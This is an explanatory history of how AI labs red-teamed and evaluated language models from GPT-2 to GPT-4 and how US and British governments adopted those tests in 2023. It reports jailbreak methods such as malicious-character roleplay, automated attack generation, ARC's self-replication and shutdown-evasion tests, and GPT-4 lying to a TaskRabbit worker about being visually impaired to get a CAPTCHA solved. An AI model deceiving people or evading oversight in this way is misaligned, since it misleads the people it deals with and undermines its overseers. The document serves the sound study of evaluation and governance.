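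In February 2019, OpenAI tried another precaution, staged release, with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it released only a version with 124 million parameters and held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then, outside groups had studied possible misuse, and the company had seen no strong evidence of it. Staged release allowed time for testing, but OpenAI alone decided when to move to the next stage.

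*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper by Tom Brown and colleagues that introduced GPT-3, assessed the model's risks. For one part of the assessment, which resembled a threat model, OpenAI monitored forums where people discussed fraud, malware and disinformation, and consulted analysts about state-backed groups. Other parts measured GPT-3's output. For 83% of 388 occupations, the model was more likely to continue a sentence with a word for a man than with one for a woman. People could tell its short news articles from human-written ones only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

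In 2021, well before GPT-4, OpenAI took a similar approach with Codex, a model that writes computer programs. The paper presenting the model reported Codex's scores on HumanEval, a new benchmark of 164 programming problems, and included a hazard analysis that covered insecure code, over-reliance on the model and effects on jobs.

In 2022, OpenAI recruited outsiders to red-team DALL-E 2, choosing them for their expertise in particular subjects. The red-teamers reported on bias, harassment, disinformation, copyright and trademarks. The resulting document, by Pamela Mishkin, Lama Ahmad and colleagues, was an early system card. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists it first in its references, followed by five later OpenAI system cards.

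### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

Anthropic ran its own red team on a much larger scale, with paid members of the public. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 crowdworkers in the United States tried to make a chatbot say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, then at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The workers made 38,961 attacks and rated about 35% of them successful.

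The workers did not know which model they were attacking. Anthropic used three sizes of model, with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, and set each up in four ways:

- A plain model, which had seen one sample conversation so that it would behave like a chatbot.
- A prompted model, which had seen 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- A model with rejection sampling, which wrote 16 replies and showed the worker only the two that an automatic scorer judged least harmful.
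- A model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which training pushes the model towards replies that the scorer prefers.

Anthropic built the scorer from the workers' choices between replies. By its scores, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no trend with size. Rejection sampling gave the most protection overall, though the largest RLHF model equalled it. Ganguli and colleagues thought the rejection-sampling models often stayed harmless by being evasive, which makes a chatbot less useful.

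The result for RLHF is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic had trained those models to do well on the same scorer that it used to judge them. The workers' ratings, which do not have this problem, showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. But these ratings were also flawed, because people often disagreed about whether an attack had worked at all. Anthropic had three other people review 1,000 of the attacks, and their agreement with each other and the original worker was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised this to 0.49.

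In earlier work with a fixed set of prompts, Anthropic had found that giving models the 14 sample conversations made them much less toxic. Against live attackers, models given these conversations did no better than models without them. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than people who could hold a conversation and change tactics.

The workers also missed a lot. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attacks. Some filled in a template, asking for insults about one group after another, because they earned more by working faster. Nobody tried to make the models write harmful code, although the models had learned from code. Anthropic's own staff found they could break the RLHF model by asking it to play a malicious character, an approach absent from the published data. Anthropic did not know whether workers who asked for bomb-making instructions could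 tell if the answers would work, and it considered asking specialist organisations to take over such tests.

Anthropic published the attacks so that others could study them and build safeguards. Ganguli and colleagues thought most organisations had strong reasons to keep such findings private, because they can be offensive, embarrassing or sensitive. They also complained that they had worked in isolation, without agreed answers to basic questions such as who should do the red-teaming and what counts as success.

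### Half a million questions from a machine

A few months earlier, a team at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had red-teamed a chatbot without human attackers. The chatbot was based on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), one language model wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier judged whether each answer was offensive. The researchers got the questions by giving another copy of Gopher the start of a list of questions to ask someone and letting it continue the list.

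This produced 500,000 different questions, and the classifier marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the question-writing model to provoke such replies. The most effective version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but its questions were repetitive, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

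Machine-written questions exposed failures that people were less likely to look for. About 36% of the questions that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the first set from Gopher. The chatbot sometimes gave offensive answers to innocent questions. With other prompts, the same method led the chatbot to reveal private training data and give out real telephone numbers as its own.

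The method could find only failures that its classifier recognized. If the classifier misses a type of insult, the chatbot can repeat that insult thousands of times without a recorded failure, and the question-writing model may neglect the same subjects. Perez and colleagues warned that the method could not find every critical oversight and proposed it as an addition to human testing. They noted that finding no failures would be evidence of low risk only for questions like those in the test.

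The failure rates therefore depend on the attacker as well as the chatbot. The same system failed on 3.7% of one set of questions and more than 40% of another, and neither figure measures how often a company's customers will get an offensive reply. The handwriting researchers of the 1950s had the same difficulty when a program did far worse on other people's characters than on those written by its inventors.

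Both experiments brought red-teaming close to benchmarking. A saved set of attacks with an automatic scorer has the fixed items and scoring rule of a benchmark, so researchers can easily run it on every new model and see whether the failure rate falls. But such a test has no live attacker, and Anthropic's own result on prompted models had shown how much difference one can make.

Majumdar and colleagues recall that when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, few people in AI had heard of red-teaming unless they had worked in the military or computer security. Benchmarks had been part of the field for decades, so the argument that governments took over a familiar practice fits benchmarks much better than red-teaming. Officials who knew of red-teaming probably knew it from defence or security, and could easily have assumed that the labs' version included an adversary and a threat model.

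### The GPT-4 system card

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. It released the model on 14 March 2023. In its announcement, OpenAI said it had spent six months adjusting the model, partly using lessons from adversarial testing (quoted in Willison 2023, *Tuesday, 14th March 2023*).

More than 50 experts took part, from fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law and education. OpenAI started with a guess about which areas were most dangerous, had the experts test those, added safeguards and tested again. The card lists twelve risk areas, several of which reappeared in government texts later that year:

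- false or nonsensical statements, which researchers call hallucinations;
- hateful, violent or otherwise harmful text;
- bias, including worse service for some groups of people;
- propaganda and deliberate disinformation;
- help with acquiring weapons;
- loss of privacy;
- cyber-attacks;
- dangerous new behaviours, such as seeking power;
- unexpected effects when the model works with other software;
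- effects on jobs and the economy;
- a faster race between AI developers;
- too much trust in the model among its users.

The weapons testers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines and found that, on the questions they chose, it shortened the research, sometimes by several hours and without loss of accuracy. They judged it most useful to people without scientific training, but its answers were often too vague to use, and its multi-step instructions tended to contain mistakes. They did not estimate how likely anyone was to use GPT-4 for this purpose. The security testers found that GPT-4 could explain some weaknesses in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them.

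One tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature and ordering compounds. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the system found similar chemicals for sale, and the tester had one delivered to a home address. OpenAI noted that somebody could use the same steps to look for alternatives to dangerous compounds. A benchmark of chemistry questions would not have revealed this risk, because it came from combining the model with other software.

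OpenAI also built automatic tests, with prompts meant to draw out hate speech, self-harm advice and help with illegal acts. Classifiers and people judged the replies. The company ran these tests on successive versions of the model during training and used the experts' findings to help decide which tests to build. It also added some of the red-teamers' prompts to the training data. By its measurements, GPT-4 complied with requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. On RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings, GPT-4 produced toxic continuations 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

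OpenAI thus partly followed the security tradition of fixing what testers find, and it published many of the findings. The GPT-4 system card prints harmful replies from an early version of the model next to refusals from the launch version. OpenAI warned that it had picked these examples to illustrate particular problems, that its safeguards were brittle, and that users could still bypass them with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. OpenAI staff ran adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before release, but they had tested similar versions earlier.

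The choice of experts shaped what they looked for. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and many had advanced degrees or industry experience. OpenAI was referring to this selection in its warning about risks "top of mind" among academics and AI firms. In the report, it thanked the red-teamers by name and said that taking part did not mean they endorsed its release plans.

### Could GPT-4 copy itself?

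The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could make money, copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down, all without human help. ARC's evaluation team later became METR.

ARC put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this program, given a cloud computer, a little money and access to a language model, could earn more money and set up more copies of itself. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a chosen person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. In the interview *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Beth Barnes, who led the team, explains that they picked the hardest steps in a plausible route to an AI takeover, watched where the model failed, and gave it better tools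 to see whether it could then succeed.

OpenAI had not allowed ARC to fine-tune the model, so the testers tried to make up for this by hand. They sometimes had GPT-4 suggest several actions and chose the best one, or corrected its false statements and let it continue. Even with this help, the versions they tested were ineffective at replicating themselves.

OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that this result was limited because ARC never had the final model, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. It wrote that ARC would have to test that version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could judge the risk reliably. OpenAI still released GPT-4 without those further tests.

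One episode from the test became famous. According to the card, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and replied that it had a vision impairment. In the card's account, the worker then provided the solution.

ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* gives a fuller account. The testers had told GPT-4 to hire a person and supplied a TaskRabbit account and a false name. Because the model had no web browser, a researcher typed and clicked for it. When the model proposed giving the CAPTCHA to a copy of itself, which could not have solved it either, the researcher replaced that idea with a hint to ask the worker. The CAPTCHA had expired by the time the model submitted the answer, and the researcher ended the test.

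GPT-4 produced the lie without a hint, so the episode is evidence that it could deceive someone in pursuit of a task, but poor evidence that it could plan and carry out such a scheme alone. In its next study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), the team stopped helping models that got stuck and stepped in only to get past refusals. According to the summary in *ARC Evals new report*, casual users who could not fine-tune GPT-4 were very unlikely to bring it close to autonomous replication, but better supporting software could help considerably, and so could fine-tuning by the labs for unrelated purposes.

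ARC's test complicates the argument that governments inherited old methods, because it had little in common with benchmarks or with the red-teaming by Anthropic's crowdworkers, and ARC was still inventing the procedure. ARC was testing for a definite threat, which much of the labs' red-teaming did not do. But it depended on OpenAI for access, and OpenAI decided which versions of the model ARC could see and what ARC could do with them.

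### Exam scores and safety tests in one report

The system card, which includes the weapons tests and ARC's experiment, also appears in OpenAI's 98-page *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), after a long list of exam results and other measures of the model's abilities. GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in about the bottom 10%, and it answered 86.4% of MMLU benchmark questions correctly.

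OpenAI also treated benchmarks as useful for safety. Before GPT-4 finished training, the company used much smaller models to predict how well it would do on most of the HumanEval programming problems, and the predictions were mostly accurate. OpenAI hoped such forecasts would become normal before large training runs, because knowing a model's abilities in advance could improve decisions about safety and release. It had no comparable forecast for help with weapons or autonomous replication, for which it did not yet have a settled test.

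On the same day, OpenAI released its testing software, OpenAI Evals, for anyone to use. People could run existing benchmarks with it or write their own, and the company planned to add benchmarks covering more kinds of failure. The release made benchmark testing much easier for outsiders to share and repeat, but it did not help them repeat the work of the 50 experts, who had spent months with versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI never released to the public.

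The report also left out much of what a model card was supposed to contain. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for giving no details of GPT-4's size, hardware, training data or training method. Outsiders could check OpenAI's MMLU score by running the benchmark on the public model, but they had to rely on the company for most of what it reported about the model's dangers.

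## How governments adopted the labs' tests in 2023

In May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, 21 researchers proposed in the paper *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that governments build regulation on tests like ARC's. Thirteen of them worked at the labs: ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The others included Paul Christiano of ARC and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal. By early November, the American and British governments had put testing at the centre of their plans for advanced AI.

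### A plan for testing extreme risks

Shevlane and colleagues counted a risk as extreme if it could kill tens of thousands of people, do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or cause political disruption on a similar scale. As a rule of thumb, they said a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful goals of its own.

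Some researchers expected alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to do harm, to be harder to build than dangerous capability evaluations. For example, a model's written answer to a tester that it does not object to being shut down is poor evidence of how it would behave if it could actually prevent a shutdown.

The plan tied test results to decisions at each stage of a model's life:

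1. Before a large training run, the developer tests earlier and smaller models and tries to forecast what the new one will be able to do. If the results are worrying, it delays the run, changes the training method or trains a weaker model.
2. During training, it repeats the tests at regular intervals and pauses if they turn up something dangerous.
3. Before release, the results go into a risk assessment, which helps the developer decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Outside researchers and auditors also get access.
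4. After release, the developer keeps testing, because users find new uses for a model and the developer may update it. It can restrict or withdraw the model at any time.
5. Throughout, a potentially dangerous model gets stronger protection against theft and tampering. For example, two people have to authorise any change to the systems that train and run it.

Shevlane and colleagues wanted governments to make external audits mandatory for highly capable general-purpose models, and to state in regulation that developers should not deploy models that pose extreme risks. They thought a mature system might require an auditor or regulator to approve a risky training run. They also advised developers to "educate policymakers" and take part in discussions about standards. Their stated aim was to help governments write any rules that might become necessary, but critics of the industry would see this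 as a way for companies to shape those rules.

### What the experts agreed on

A survey from the same month seemed to show that experts overwhelmingly supported such testing. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks). The 51 who replied rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the average rating was 1.39. Dangerous capability evaluations, red-teaming, third-party model audits and pre-release risk assessments were each supported by 98% of respondents.

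The near-unanimity is only limited evidence of consensus. Schuett and colleagues drew some of the statements from what the labs already did or planned to do, and they suspected that the abstract wording raised agreement. For example, someone who thinks a week of red-teaming is enough and someone who wants a year can both agree that labs should do it. The researchers also chose the sample by hand, and 25 of the respondents worked at the labs. Lab staff gave higher ratings on average (1.54) than people from civil society (1.36) or universities (1.16).

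Respondents agreed most with practices that labs could carry out or commission without a government, and less with proposals that involved the state. Registering large training runs with a government body averaged 1.1, and notifying one before releasing a powerful model averaged 0.9. Lab staff averaged 0.5 on notification and academics averaged 1.5, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

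Schuett and colleagues also offered a simple model of how AI practices become law. Companies try out different methods, the best become accepted practice, standards bodies adopt them, and legislators then write the standards into law. They hoped the survey would help establish which practices were accepted. Critics of evaluation-based governance describe much the same process and object to it, but these researchers, at a policy institute called the Centre for the Governance of AI, were openly trying to advance it.

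### Two thousand testers at DEF CON

On 4 May 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The same day, the administration announced that seven AI developers had agreed to let the public test their models at the DEF CON hacker conference in August. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), the exercise would inform researchers and the public and let companies fix any problems testers found.

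Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, reports that the White House science office gave the organisers technical help in planning the Generative Red Team Challenge. The organisers drew the risks from two government documents, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Their slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, include a task in which contestants had to get a model to claim a qualification that could mislead people, such as being a licensed therapist. The format resembled the labs' red-teaming, but the government had influenced what the testers looked for.

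Over two and a half days, 2,244 people took part. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* gives 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations, or about eight conversations per person and nine messages in each. That is enough to find many quick tricks, but it leaves little time for attacks that need expertise or patience.

Mislove, an official in the science office, declared the method a success on 29 August, while the organisers were still analysing the results. Mislove wrote that external red-teaming had long helped to find new risks in cybersecurity, and that the event had shown people could adapt it to AI on a large scale. This is fairly direct evidence that officials trusted the test because it was familiar. But they were familiar with red-teaming from computer security, and the labs' looser version benefited from that practice's reputation.

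The full findings came out in 2024, after the main American policy decisions of 2023. According to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*, the report covered 2,702 submissions. Contestants found it fairly hard to make the chatbots break their own rules but easy to make them state falsehoods. CyberScoop was gloomier, reporting that the event exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems. People at Google, the AI company Cohere and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence were among those who wrote the report, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. They described their analysis as independent, but Google was one of the companies that had supplied models for the contest.

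### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, three weeks before DEF CON, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's administration. *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* (Diamond, 2023) reports that the companies and officials had been negotiating the text since May, and that officials had also consulted AI safety and ethics experts from outside the industry.

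The first commitment was to internal and external red-teaming. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists five subjects that testers must take seriously: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyber-attacks; a model's use of tools and other systems; its ability to copy itself; and societal risks such as bias. The companies also promised to publish reports on major new models, closely resembling system cards, with the safety evaluations they had run, the results of adversarial tests and the models' important limitations.

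Officials acknowledged to Diamond that some companies had already put some of the commitments into practice. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* paraphrased one official as telling reporters that the commitments would change the status quo "in some cases". *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, pointed out that the companies would red-team their models before release anyway, and that the pledge did not specify what the tests would involve or who would do them.

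For the first time, all seven companies agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release. Most already red-teamed their systems internally, and OpenAI had used outsiders for GPT-4. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, told Diamond that external red-teaming would prepare the way for government oversight, and the article suggests that a regulator or licensing body might one day take over the testing. Reed called the commitments a "bridge" to regulation, and the document describes them as a first step towards binding rules. Officials admitted that they had no way to enforce the commitments until such rules existed.

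The commitments also covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so a company could release a new model at GPT-4's level without having to test it. In September, the administration published a version for more companies, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which compares each new model with the same company's previous best and so includes models from companies behind the frontier. But the five subjects apply only where they are relevant to the model's capabilities and use, and the company decides what is relevant.

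More seriously, the text does not say what a company should do with a bad result. Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it has no rule on how red-teaming should affect a decision to release. Nor does the text require a company to brief senior managers before they decide, or to let outsiders test the final version instead of an earlier one. ARC had run into the last of these problems with GPT-4. Shevlane and colleagues had made the link between results and decisions the core of their plan. The White House therefore adopted the tests but left out the part of the plan that could have burdened companies most.

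Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose work would include standardised evaluations and best practices. In the July commitments, the companies had promised to create or join such a forum. The government had thus encouraged them to write shared red-teaming standards, alongside any that NIST might produce.

### Executive Order 14110

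On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which mentions red-teaming eight times. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...". OpenAI had borrowed an almost identical definition from an earlier publication for the GPT-4 system card, and the White House may have used the same source.

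The order keeps parts of the definition but replaces the attacker's mindset with "adversarial methods". Teams use these methods, often in collaboration with the developer, to look for harmful or discriminatory outputs, unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse the system. A company could meet this definition without deciding whom it was defending against.

Under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly capable models that perform very well, or that someone could easily modify to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples included helping untrained people to make weapons and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its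 developer had added safeguards. Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb similarly has a developer look at the model's abilities and assume that someone will misuse them.

Because nobody could measure such abilities reliably, the order used computing power as a temporary stand-in. Developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second and met a condition on its network speed. At that rate, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 11.6 days, though real training runs are less efficient.

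The order required developers to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) and their red-team results. NIST had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until then, developers had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order set no score at which a developer had to hold a model back.

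President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it (note to the US Code, reproduced by CustomsMobile). Another order that month directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

### From the system card to the order

The table compares the twelve risk areas in the GPT-4 system card with the subjects the White House chose for red-teaming in July and for interim test reports in October. "Dropped" means only that a subject is missing from the list of tests. For example, the October order dealt with jobs and privacy elsewhere, and the July commitments included research on privacy.

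| Risk area in OpenAI's system card, March 2023 | White House commitments, July 2023 | Order 14110 in the Federal Register, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with acquiring weapons | Carried over for biological, chemical and radiological weapons; nuclear weapons dropped | Carried over for biological weapons only |
| Cyber-attacks | Carried over | Carried over |
| Dangerous new behaviours | Carried over for self-replication only | Carried over for self-replication only |
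| Interaction with other software | Carried over; control of physical systems added | Carried over as the use of tools to influence events |
| Bias | Carried over | Dropped |
| False or nonsensical statements | Dropped | Dropped |
| Hateful, violent or otherwise harmful text | Dropped | Dropped |
| Propaganda and disinformation | Dropped | Dropped |
| Loss of privacy | Dropped | Dropped |
| Effects on jobs and the economy | Dropped | Dropped |
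| A faster race between developers | Dropped | Dropped |
| Too much trust in the model | Dropped | Dropped |

Control of physical systems is the only subject on the two government lists without a clear counterpart in the system card. Five of the card's twelve areas appear on the July list and four on the October list. Some entries are debatable, since "influence" over events could cover propaganda, and the order's general definition of red-teaming mentions harmful and discriminatory outputs. The order also told the Department of Energy to develop its own tests for nuclear and chemical threats, so federal testing still covered those subjects after they were dropped from the companies' interim reports.

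The overlap does not prove that officials worked from the card. They were already worried about cyber-attacks, and Ee and O'Brien mention a bill from two senators on whether AI could help people develop new pathogens. The government would probably have listed both subjects even if OpenAI had published nothing. The omissions also show that officials made their own choices. They kept mostly subjects related to national security and left out mostly those about a chatbot's everyday failings or its effects on society.

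Self-replication is better evidence that governments took their tests from the labs. Few people outside AI safety would have thought of testing for it, but ARC had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for it before their wider release. In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited it to a US Senate subcommittee as an example of a dangerous capability to test for. It was on the White House's list two months later.

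Shevlane and colleagues had named nine dangerous capabilities, but the July list includes only cyber-attack, acquiring weapons and self-replication. Experts had already tested GPT-4 for all three. The list omits deception, long-term planning and a model's awareness of its own situation, for which tests were less developed. Officials seem to have preferred dangers that already had tests. Propaganda is an exception, since OpenAI's experts had tested GPT-4 for it but the White House left it out.

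### Bletchley and the two institutes

Two days after Biden signed the order, the British government opened an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in signing a declaration that gave developers of frontier models a particular responsibility for safety, including through testing. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help to test models before and after release. The agreement was voluntary, so governments still needed the companies to give them access.

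Britain and the United States both set up bodies to evaluate AI models. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned a government taskforce, with initial funding of £100 million, into the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. The US Commerce Department announced its own institute within NIST. In the 1980s NIST had scored the government's own speech recognition contests, run by DARPA, but this time the government was adopting tests that AI labs had developed.

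Few organizations had experience that the new institutes could draw on. In a 2024 review of AI regulation, the research group Convergence Analysis reported that developing and running evaluations was one of the British institute's three core functions. It also reported that METR, formerly ARC's evaluation team, had worked with the taskforce that preceded the institute. It called METR arguably the only reputable outside group auditing frontier models for dangers other than misalignment. The labs were doing most of the serious research on safety evaluations privately.

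People moved into government along with the methods. Jade Leung, who had worked on Shevlane and colleagues' paper while at OpenAI, joined the British institute, and Christiano became head of AI safety at the American one in 2024. Governments taking over existing methods would be likely to hire such people, but so would any government that had to hire specialists quickly in a field with very few of them.

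Adoption of the labs' tests in 2023 was mostly voluntary and happened mainly in the United States and Britain. Convergence Analysis found that no major legislation yet included AI-specific tests like METR's. China required developers of public chatbots to file a security self-assessment, whose contents outsiders could not see. The EU was drafting a law that relied partly on conformity assessment, in which a maker or an outside body checks a product against set requirements.

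### Licences, liability, audits and a pause

Governments had other options that year, and some lab leaders supported them. In May, Altman proposed to the Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also wanted compulsory independent audits. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, backed a "licensing regime for highly capable models" on the day his company signed the July commitments (O'Brien and Miller, 2023, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*).

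In an open letter in March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called on labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers included Bengio; Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI; and Elon Musk, who launched the AI company xAI later that year. They also asked for liability for harm caused by AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed making it easier to sue AI companies, and later added a licensing plan.

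None of these became federal law in 2023. The July commitments named no auditor, and the October order did not require companies to hire one. Labs did not stop training larger models. Neither document included a pause triggered by a test result, which Shevlane and colleagues had proposed, although the idea scored 1.6 out of 2 in the expert survey. Lab staff rated it somewhat lower (1.4) than other respondents did (1.9), but again the difference was not statistically significant.

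These episodes are some evidence against the idea that companies steered governments towards testing because it placed little burden on them. A licence that an agency can withdraw would be much more burdensome than a promise to do red-teaming. But licensing might also have suited the largest companies. O'Brien and Miller report that experts and smaller competitors feared the cost of compliance would push newcomers out and favour OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. A chief executive also risks little by asking for a law that Congress is unlikely to pass.

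The Biden administration chose testing partly because it could start at once. The president could negotiate promises and order agencies to collect information, but a general licensing system or new liability rules would have needed Congress. The July document said openly that managing AI's risks would require new laws and enforcement. The limits on presidential power were a reason to choose testing whether or not officials were used to benchmarks or overrated them.

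### How new were the tests?

Dangerous capability evaluations came largely from researchers worried about AI catastrophe, and there is a good case that they were not inherited from machine learning at all. They also had a different purpose from benchmarks. Developers compete for high scores on MMLU, but Shevlane and colleagues wanted a high score on a test of weapons-building ability to stop a launch. They wrote that misuse and misalignment called for "a new generation of model evaluations", and that existing methods were most useful for detecting incompetence.

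The methods also differed. The tests needed careful elicitation and had to allow for a model that deliberately behaved well during testing, a problem that did not arise with Highleyman's punch cards. Researchers later examined models' internal workings as well as their answers.

But the new tests resembled the old ones in some ways. Shevlane and colleagues wanted quantitative scores where possible, and tasks of widely varying difficulty, so that researchers could track a model's progress towards a danger threshold. They suggested keeping some test items private so that developers could not train on them, the same precaution Bledsoe had taken with handwriting. They warned that a developer who trained a model just to pass the tests would resemble Volkswagen, which had rigged its cars to pass emissions tests.

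The labs were already using these tests when governments took them up, so the claim that governments adopted existing tests holds fairly well for the American documents of 2023, at least for their choice of subjects. It holds less well for benchmarks. The order did tell NIST to create benchmarks for harmful capabilities, but officials borrowed most directly from expert red-teaming, together with a replication test less than a year old. That test was probably too new for officials to have overlooked its faults out of familiarity.

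The officials who approved the July commitments knew that evaluation methods were immature. The text describes safety and capability evaluations as "an open area of scientific inquiry" in which more work remained. This suggests that policymakers did not simply mistake the tests for proof of safety, though Mislove's verdict on DEF CON a month later was much less cautious.

The caveat that evaluation was unsettled had little effect on what companies had to do. A government in that position could demand a wider safety margin, or refuse to rely on companies' own results until better tests existed. The administration asked for more research and used the companies' tests in the meantime. In the October order, it told the Department of Energy to build its testing tools from "existing solutions where possible". It also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring red-team results and NIST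 270 days to explain how to produce them. For up to six months, companies would report results from whatever tests they had chosen to run.

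## What testing has cost the companies, 2022 to 2026

The big labs already did most of the testing that the American government asked for in 2023, so the request added little to their costs. The cost of testing can include the testers' pay, the staff and computers needed to run the tests, and the losses from delaying a release until the results are in or cancelling it if they are bad. For GPT-4, the months of waiting probably cost much more than the testers' pay, which was tiny compared with the cost of training.

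### What OpenAI paid the GPT-4 testers

For the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the roughly 50 outside experts who tested GPT-4. Each expert spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and most of the interviewees earned about $100 an hour. The usual figure for the cost of training GPT-4 comes from Sam Altman, who was asked at an MIT event in April 2023 whether it had cost $100 million and replied that it had cost more.

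| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 50 | 50 |
| Hours each | 10 | 40 |
| Total hours | 500 | 2,000 |
| Total pay at $100 an hour | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Share of a $100 million training cost | 0.05% | 0.2% |

Even the high estimate is only about one person's working year. The hourly rate is the least certain number, because it comes from a minority of the testers and some of the others may have worked unpaid. But even if all 50 had worked 40 hours at $1,000 an hour, OpenAI would have paid them $2 million, or 2% of the training cost.

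OpenAI got useful results for this money. Lauren Kahn, of the Council on Foreign Relations, tested how GPT-4 might help someone carry out a cyber-attack on military systems, and it gave more detailed instructions than she had expected. After OpenAI retrained the model using the testers' findings, Kahn and other security testers found its answers considerably safer. Many of the testers told Murgia the assessment was rigorous.

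The testing was thin in places, however. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, found that GPT-4 invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester. Wider coverage would have cost little in pay. For GPT-4o, released in 2024, OpenAI used more than 100 outside testers who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages, according to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. At the GPT-4 testers' hours and rates, paying 100 people would cost $100,000 to $400,000.

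### Staff, computing and seven months of waiting

The calculation leaves out OpenAI's own employees. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, they decide which risks to test and whom to recruit, choose which versions of the model testers will see, build the testing interface and write the instructions. Afterwards they sort the findings and turn some into automatic tests. To see a model's abilities before the company adds safeguards, testers need a non-standard version, which can take separate technical resources to run.

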